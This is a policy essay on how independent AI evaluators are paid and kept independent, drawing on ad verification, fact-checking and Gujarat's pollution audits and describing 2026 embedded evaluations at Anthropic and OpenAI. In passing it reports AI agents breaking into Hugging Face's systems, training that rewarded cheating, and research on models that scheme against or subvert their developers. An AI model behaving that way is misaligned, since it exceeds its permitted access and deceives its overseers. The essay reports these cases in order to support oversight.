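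The most important disagreement is over whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots. Adalytics wrote that invoices and logs from several large advertisers suggested they had. DoubleVerify replied that it had removed from the bill or flagged for a refund every cited ad it could find in its records. Both claims rely on private records. A DoubleVerify client showed its logs to the trade publication AdExchanger, whose article *Verification providers missed easy to spot bots says Adalytics* reports that they recorded HTTP Archive's bot under its declared name. At least one company in the chain therefore had the information needed to recognise the bot. Even if every client got its money back, those who paid extra for pre-bid avoidance did not get all the protection they had bought.

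DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising. Adalytics called the suit an attempt "to shut down First Amendment-protected discourse", according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. On 27 April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let most of the claims proceed.

The judge did not decide whether the report was wrong. Tushnet notes that DoubleVerify did not allege that most of the disputed statements were literally false. DoubleVerify argues that the statements implied its clients regularly pay for bot views. The judge found this plausible enough for the case to go forward, and found that the report's long list of caveats did not disclaim the implication. Adalytics had also sent a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment, and it sells a competing service, both of which counted against it. An outside group that tests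 AI filters and publishes the failures could face a similar suit, and might not have the money to defend itself.

DoubleVerify's shareholders have also sued, in a class action filed in May 2025 and listed by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims* describes a separate suit alleging that the company overbilled clients for ads shown to bots. The audience-measurement company Nielsen has nevertheless agreed to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion. TheWrap's *Nielsen to Acquire DoubleVerify for Over $2 Billion* reports that the deal is expected to close in early 2027.

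Like Egan-Jones in the credit-rating market, Adalytics is a smaller rival with its own commercial motives, and it published results that the established firms had no reason to publish. It could do so because bots had recorded the ads on open websites without anyone's permission.

### When the payer leaves

The fact-checkers in Meta's programme had one large client, Meta. They chose posts, investigated them and published a verdict. Meta then decided what to do about each post, usually labelling it and showing it to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, and it did so that April. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write for free.

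Meta's American fact-checking partners lost their fees from the company within months. For years, Meta had been among the largest sources of income for members of the International Fact-Checking Network, the field's umbrella body, according to the network's surveys, and no other platform was buying fact-checks on the same scale. Meta kept the programme running in other countries at the time, but its partners there now knew how quickly it could end. The fact-checkers had no equivalent of the irrevocable trust that protects Meta's Oversight Board between payments.

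Advertising verification firms have many more clients, so losing any one of them would not ruin a firm. But large brands buy much of their advertising through a handful of agencies, and a government can pressure those agencies.

NewsGuard rates news websites for reliability and sells the ratings to consumers and to advertisers, who use them to decide where to run ads. Some conservative websites with low scores accused it of bias. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection regulator, demanded records of NewsGuard's methods and communications, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reported that this was one of 17 demands in an inquiry into whether the advertising industry had conspired to deprive "disfavored" media of revenue.

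The FTC then approved the agency group Omnicom's purchase of its rival Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom not use news ratings, according to FIRE, the free-speech organisation that represents NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. In April three more agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled a separate case by agreeing not to collude in using NewsGuard or similar firms to control how they buy ads. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the FTC then told the court it no longer needed to investigate NewsGuard.

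On 30 June 2026, NewsGuard asked an appeals court to overturn a ruling that denied it an injunction against the FTC's investigation, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026).

Advertising agencies may well have broken competition law by coordinating, and the courts have not settled whether the FTC violated NewsGuard's rights. Either way, the FTC restricted NewsGuard's sales without proving that any of its ratings were wrong. An evaluator that judged AI models on politically contested questions, such as bias or misinformation, could lose its customers in the same way.

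### Ads in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and has expanded them quickly. By May, businesses could buy ads directly or through partners and pay per click, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI also dropped its $50,000 minimum spend. In September, Amazon's ad-buying platform started selling ChatGPT ads in a US pilot, as Rijo reported in *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers* (2026).

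ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model works out what the user wants from the whole conversation, and an auction then helps decide which ad to show. OpenAI does the matching itself because it does not share conversations with advertisers. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising work, said in an interview with Debra (*OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*) that advertisers bring the budgets and "we control the decisioning".

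Outside companies can help advertisers measure sales by tracking purchases and estimating how many came from ChatGPT ads. Checking where an ad appeared is harder, because each conversation is private and may change subject halfway through, whereas a news article looks much the same to everyone who opens it. Demand Gen Report's *Ads Are Coming to AI Chatbots. Can the Industry Verify Them?* asks whether an ad's context is the last answer, the whole conversation or the user's general purpose.

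Until the autumn, advertisers had to rely on OpenAI's own figures. In June, according to Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement*, these figures did not prove that a real person had seen an ad. On 5 October IAS announced that it was reporting on ChatGPT ads for a few selected advertisers, and OpenAI said it was developing pilots with both IAS and DoubleVerify. IAS's chief executive, quoted in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), said that the company's evaluation would test OpenAI's safeguards in a range of scenarios while keeping users' real conversations private.

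OpenAI permits outside verification on terms that it largely controls. IAS has not disclosed its price, its method or its commercial arrangement with OpenAI, as Rijo noted in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether advertisers or OpenAI are paying for the check. A test on invented scenarios also cannot measure how often ads appear in unsuitable real conversations.

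DoubleVerify's position is also awkward because it charges by volume, so it gains when advertisers move money to ChatGPT, and it needs OpenAI's permission to work there. Its sales-measurement business reported that WeightWatchers won customers through ChatGPT ads at a cost 15.3 percent below its paid-search benchmark. That result may be accurate, but OpenAI publicised it in the same announcement that named DoubleVerify as a future judge of its safeguards.

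### Whose safety advertisers pay for

Advertising could pay for a lot of checking. Suppose advertisers spend $5 billion a year on chatbot ads and add 1.4 percent for verification, the same proportion as in the billion-ad example. That would raise $70 million a year, enough for 35 evaluations at $2 million each. It is less clear whether advertisers would pay for the checks that users need.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) partly protects both advertisers and users. It lists "brand-unsafe" subjects, such as hate, fraud, terrorism and misinformation. It also lists "sensitive user contexts" in which an ad might upset or exploit someone, including grief, serious illness and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. For both lists, the policy requires withholding the ad but does not govern ChatGPT's answer.

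Checks on ad placement don't measure whether the model's answer is safe. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he feels desperate and asks whether he can stop taking his medication. The system detects a sensitive conversation and shows no ad, so the check records a success even if the model gives him dangerous advice. Or suppose a woman asks for a mountain walk and the model recommends a route that is deadly in winter. Hiking is a suitable subject for advertising, so an ad for boots appears below the answer and the check records another success.

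The two interests overlap in places. An advertiser has some reason to care about accuracy when its ad runs below advice on the same subject. A dentist, for example, would not want to appear under false claims about teeth. Such cases may become more common, because in April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Testers who run thousands of scenarios about self-harm or fraud also see the model's answers, and could grade them for accuracy at little extra cost.

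Grading AI answers would help users only if someone ordered the grading and published the results. An advertiser that learns the answers are bad can protect itself by moving its ads elsewhere, so it has no reason to pay for a public report. It also has no reason to pay for checks on an AI agent that works inside a company's software and shows no ads.

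## How evaluators of AI models are paid

Evaluators of AI models get much of their money from charities and some from developers and governments. A few also sell software. They rely on these sources because advertisers have little reason to pay for public reports on AI models.

### Where the money comes from now

METR gets most of its income from gifts. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Other funders it lists include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, funds that pool gifts from many people, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). METR also has a small paid contract to advise the European AI Office. METR does not list amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could survive losing its largest donor.

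METR's *Why donate?* says that METR bans gifts from AI developers' staff and gifts made at their direction. An OpenAI employee therefore can't avoid the ban by asking a charitable fund to donate instead. The ban does not mention outside investors in AI companies, who may have as much at stake in a favourable report as employees do.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also relies on donations. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives, but *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that it accepts credits for free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

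Evaluators have a reasonable defense for taking credits. If a test uses $200,000 of model time at list price, an evaluator that refused credits would have to pay that amount to the company it was testing, which is a questionable way to gain independence. But the company can stop providing credits. Having six suppliers doesn't help much, because an evaluator can't test Google's model with Amazon's credits.

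Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. It takes a different view of fees, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay. It generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

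The rule against tying payment to outcomes resembles the 2008 agreement that made bond issuers pay rating agencies upfront, and it leaves a similar gap. A developer cannot pay Apollo more for a favorable report on its current model, but it can still decide whether to hire Apollo to evaluate the next model.

Apollo has good reason to want paying clients. It started on charitable funding, including a grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*), and at its launch in 2023 it expected a $1.4 million shortfall in its first year. By its first anniversary it also had a government contract from UK AISI to develop tests for deception (Apollo Research, 2024). But in December 2024 it was still seeking recurring seven-figure donations, and its leaders were spending "a lot" of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

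When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on evaluations in 2025, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years, and it set a higher bar for companies that operate for profit. An evaluator on a six-month grant has to start looking for the next one almost immediately.

Software is another possible source of income. Apollo promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, offers Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents did. Neither has disclosed what its product earns. If ordinary businesses bought such software, an evaluator might not have to depend on developers' fees. But it could also have a reason to publicise the problems its product detects, since concern about them could increase sales.

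Governments run their own evaluators and pay private ones. Britain has UK AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both started with small budgets by the industry's standards. Britain put £100 million into UK AISI's predecessor in 2023, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American centre in 2024.

### The promises of autumn 2026

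Until this year, most outside evaluators tested a model through the developer's ordinary interface or a version with slightly more access. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer and have access to its internal systems.

A smaller exercise in the summer had shown why access matters. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers working with METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed how the agents had cooperated. The scope the researchers had agreed with OpenAI on 29 July excluded how the behaviour arose during training. On the day they published, OpenAI reported that training had reinforced complex cheating in a run that contributed to the model responsible. METR takes no cash from OpenAI, so fear of losing a fee can't explain why the researchers left out that question.

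In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR, who would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

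Amodei cited the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own employees, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have.

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is at least $200 million a year each on average, or 40 times the size of Open Philanthropy's largest grants. These figures cover investment in capacity and don't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture for an evaluation. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that scared customers away could hurt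 that work.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge by signatories to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than employee-level access. Under that wording, a developer could pay the evaluator or leave donors to pay, choose the questions itself, and remove anything it wanted from the report. It could also replace one evaluator with another and still keep the pledge.

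At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described the promises as welcome but said they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if developers ignored the evaluators' findings.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's donors pay the six employees' wages.

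Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). But it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

Three weeks later, METR published its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, a broader right than the one it had described in October, which covered only set categories. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

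This reason is plausible, since a company's rivals would especially want to know how it speeds up its research. Anthropic also did not suppress bad news in general. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, which alarmed enough people to prompt calls for new regulation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. METR could also say how much its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

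Readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust, like investors in mortgage securities who saw the rating but not the loans behind it. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, required less trust. It found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Deeper access probably leads to more redaction, because the evaluator sees more that a company would want to hide.

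### Four agreements with OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this might well be true, but that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise in September.

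Transluce has published the clearest terms. Its staff have six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff take payment, while OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

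Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training rewards models for subverting their developers and whether anyone would notice the models' reasoning for doing so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

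METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and to set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies desks and equipment | Anthropic grants the access | Anthropic |
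| Accenture at Anthropic | Both companies invest; any fee is undisclosed | The two companies | No settled rule |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Any fee is undisclosed; OpenAI supplies computing | The two agreed on the questions but dispute the access | OpenAI, on request |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Centred on the needs of OpenAI's researchers | Undisclosed |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI and METR agree on the run; METR sets priorities within it | Subject to OpenAI's publication protocol |
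| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI decides on extra access | OpenAI, on request |

No law requires either developer to host these evaluators, so a developer can end the arrangement by withdrawing access. The evaluators can also leave. Transluce's published terms have no clause on ending the pilot early, which would matter if its staff found something embarrassing partway through. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

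Critics quickly objected to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The head of this work at OpenAI said the groups would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

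By early December Apollo was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the agreement. Still, Apollo criticised OpenAI in public while Apollo staff were working on site there, which is some evidence that it has not become lenient. Its right to describe the limits on its work made the criticism easier.

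### Free of the money, short of the access

Brundage said publicly that AVERI "didn't take any compensation" for its audit of Google DeepMind, so the audit is a good case for separating the two kinds of dependence.

An evaluator normally sends its test questions through the developer's service, where the developer can read them and could train its next model to answer them well. For this audit, AVERI and its partners instead put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Both sides approved the code before it ran. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, so Google never saw the questions.

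This reduced Google's power over the test, but Google kept considerable power in other ways. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the record of which code had run. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. The model was the fastest and cheapest of its family, so the result would have mattered less than one for Google's most capable model. Only Google received the findings, in a confidential report, while the public got a description of the method but no safety score.

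AVERI was testing a method, so it may have been fair to keep the score private in exchange for Google's help. But people who wanted to know whether Gemini was safe learned nothing from the audit, even though the auditor had no financial reason to please Google.

Encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing, according to the technical report. The main expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, which donors had to pay for because free credits don't cover it.

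Goodfire's researchers will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. The findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but it is unclear from the terms he quotes whether OpenAI is paying.

The prospect of being bought by a developer may influence an evaluator more than a fee does. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. If publishing a harsh report cut the chance of a similar sale in future by even one percentage point, Goodfire's owners would lose $50 million on average, probably far more than any fee. The refusal might mean that Goodfire values its independence, or that its owners hope for a better price.

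The work is still useful to OpenAI, whose researchers may well build safer models because of it, just as any company benefits from a good supplier. But others should count it as an independent check only if the published findings include some that OpenAI would rather have kept private.

### A small circle of donors and staff

Gyges disputes METR's independence on social as well as legal grounds. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

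People who fear human extinction from AI have made evaluation one of their main projects, through organisations such as Apollo, METR and UK AISI. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that this work has ended up helping the companies, because a friendly outside test lets a developer take credit for caution while carrying on as before.

One METR staff member wrote that METR did not want to lend developers false credibility, and had publicly corrected the idea that it had official oversight relationships with all of them and would raise the alarm about anything serious. In a separate argument over whether METR was drawing talent away from other safety work, someone on METR's side said that only two or three of its employees had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. A critic who looked through the staff list recognised about half the names as people who had been around the field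 for four to eight years. Both could be right, because someone can spend years around the field without holding a full-time job in it.

METR's donor list is better evidence against the charge that its funders form a narrow circle, but it is only partial evidence. The list includes Pew and Packard, general foundations with interests far from AI. It also includes Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which give heavily to work on catastrophic risks. Without amounts, nobody can judge how much of the money comes from each group.

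A donor who expects a catastrophe might welcome a frightening report, while an evaluator with friends at the company might soften it. These pressures need not cancel out, and neither corrects for donors' influence on which harms are studied. METR studies loss of control and Apollo studies scheming, as one would expect if donors worry about extinction. Transluce also works on child safety and manipulation, but harms that worry few donors may go unexamined.

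### Few people and expensive ones

Gyges also calls METR too small for the job. METR's website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership. The six at Anthropic are about a quarter of that number, and METR also has to carry out the OpenAI assessments. If two more developers asked for teams of six, METR would have almost nobody left for its own research.

At least one person at METR has argued that developers' willingness to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. Apollo's experience in 2024 also suggests that staffing was not the main obstacle. It hired five people in six months and got its first choice every time, but complained about fundraising. Both accounts, however, predate embedding, which takes far more staff time than testing a model from outside. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to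 the systems they assess, and that testing a complete agent, including the software around the model, remains expensive.

Pay makes the shortage harder to fix, because evaluators and developers both want to hire people who understand the most advanced models. Suppose a developer offers such a researcher $1 million a year in salary and shares. An evaluator that matched this offer for a team of six would spend $6 million a year. That is more than the largest grant in Open Philanthropy's range, and the grant might have to last two years. At $300,000 each, the team would cost $1.8 million a year, but each member would give up $700,000 a year by staying.

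The independence rules add to the cost. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This is sensible, but a researcher who leaves a developer with valuable shares must then sell them or stay away from the evaluations where inside knowledge would help most. Nonprofits can't offer valuable shares to replace them, so they can hire only people who care enough about the work to accept less money. Those people may well come from the small circle the critics complain about, so higher pay might widen the range of views among evaluators as well as increase their number.

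### Should the public pay?

The argument for subsidizing independent evaluations starts with their benefit to the public. UK AISI describes them as a way to check companies' safety claims and encourage companies to do better. It adds that the science is too young to certify a system as safe. A government subsidy would therefore buy better information, but only if someone published it. Subsidizing confidential reports, such as the one Google received, would mostly help the developer. A grant could require the evaluator to publish at least its conclusions and to state what the developer had removed.

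A subsidy also makes sense only if private buyers won't pay for the work, and the evidence on that is mixed. Apollo charges fees, and Anthropic expects to spend $1 billion, so developers do pay for some evaluation. But Apollo doubts that it could sell assessments of training runs as help with debugging. A developer's own engineers know best how to fix the faults they are already working on, and outsiders are most useful on questions the developer has least reason to ask. If Apollo is right, private buyers will keep funding evaluations that developers find useful, and the shortfall will be in those that developers find uncomfortable.

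Funding also affects how freely an evaluator can refuse clients. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year, with $2 million coming from each of three developers and the rest from donors. If one developer insists on a scope too narrow to produce a meaningful result, the evaluator would lose a fifth of its budget and several jobs by refusing. If the whole $10 million came from public money, it would lose no income.

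The evaluator would still lose its access. Apollo went ahead with the OpenAI pilot even though it had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. A bigger grant might not have changed that decision, because six people inside OpenAI can learn things that nobody outside can. A subsidy makes it easier to refuse a bad offer, but to get a better one, a government would have to require access or give developers an incentive to provide it.

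Opponents worry that public money brings political control. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that slows them down, and an evaluator that depends on annual grants will know this. Both national institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became CAISI. The new names are little evidence of the quality of the tests, but they show how quickly a government can change what it wants from an evaluator. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the American centre would also get a new director. Multi-year grants, given through a body that ministers cannot easily overrule, would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

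The state can build tests in its own institute, develop them jointly with hired experts, or pay outsiders to work alone. Using its own institute suits work with classified information, but it is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow. Paying outsiders to work alone gives ministers the least influence over the findings, though they still decide who gets the money.

A more practical objection is that public budgets are small. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year, 20 times what Congress allowed for the American centre in 2024. If public grants stay near the 2024 level, subsidised evaluators will keep losing staff to developers and to consultancies that developers pay. A modest subsidy could still help if it funded work that nobody else pays for, such as testing released models without the developer's permission.

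Mixing public and private money would limit the influence of any one source, including the donors who now shape what evaluators study. METR already mixes the two on a small scale. Mixed funding protects an evaluator only if the evaluator could survive losing its largest funder, so a government could reasonably ask grant recipients to publish how much each funder gives as well as the funders' names.

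According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a plan ready by 15 December for how governments could help embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. Anthropic knows the practical problems better than most governments do, but it would be helping to design how the people who evaluate it are paid.

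## Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

A developer that hires its own evaluator can hire a different one next time. Donors and governments have so far offered too little money to replace what developers pay. With a pooled fee, developers would still pay for evaluations but would no longer choose the evaluators. Every developer would be legally required to pay into a common fund, which would assign the evaluators and pay them.

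### Four decisions in one contract

Someone has to pay for an evaluation, choose the evaluator, set the price and check the evaluator's work. In an ordinary contract the developer pays, chooses the evaluator and negotiates the price, and often nobody checks the work, so people tend to discuss all four tasks as a single question of who pays.

Changing only one of these decisions may achieve little. If a fund pays but developers select the evaluators, lenient evaluators still get the most work. If a fund selects the evaluators but developers negotiate the price, a developer can offer $200,000 for a job that costs $2 million to do properly. If a fund selects the evaluators and negotiates the price but nobody checks the results, an evaluator can get paid without running the tests.

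The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment that depends on the findings. This rule, like Apollo's similar one, would still let a developer drop an evaluator whose report it disliked.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing all four decisions comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

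Under the rules, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors never took the samples.

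Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
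- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

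Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. The auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range.

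Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some continued, since auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, while 14 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, though they had other evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

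The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports about an AI model would probably also change a developer's behaviour most where someone was likely to act on them.

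### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package because their sample was too small to test each separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment or central payment contributed.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The difference therefore can't be due to the new system having better or generally richer auditors.

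The evidence for two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But nobody randomised the timing, and by then auditors had also seen their first-year accuracy scores and the researchers had drawn new assignments. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a repeat visit to one of their plants.

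The parts probably depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing the numbers. If plants chose their own auditors, they could reward leniency by rehiring. The Gujarat results would therefore not be evidence for an AI evaluation fund that pooled the money but left out the repeat tests.

The experiment also did not test collecting a pooled fee from the plants. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so no plant had to pay into it or had any reason to dispute the size of the charge.

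They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat later adopted parts of the system. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that new guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. The revised scheme dates from January 2015 and cites the study, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research. It is unclear whether the gains will last, since Duflo and colleagues warned that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

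### Boards and funds that already exist

Several regulators charge companies for oversight, but they divide the four decisions differently. The table below compares the two Gujarat systems with three arrangements that Kalkar and colleagues use as models for AI.

| Model | Who bears the cost | Who selects the judge | Who sets the price | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Plant and auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
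| Gujarat, experiment | Research funds | A random draw | The researchers | Engineering colleges |
| Audits of US listed companies | The company, which also pays a fee towards the oversight board | The company | Company and auditor | The oversight board |
| US drug reviews | Drug companies, through fees | Nobody outside the regulator, whose own staff judge | The law | Congress oversees the regulator |
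| UK "skilled person" reviews | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | Whoever appoints the reviewer | The regulator |

The model that people most often suggest for AI is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects and can punish the auditors of US listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets it charge the companies a compulsory fee, and the SEC approves its budget. But the fee pays only for a check on the auditors. Each company still hires its own auditor, and Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule.

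Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Such a body could punish careless work, but developers could still pick the friendliest accredited evaluator.

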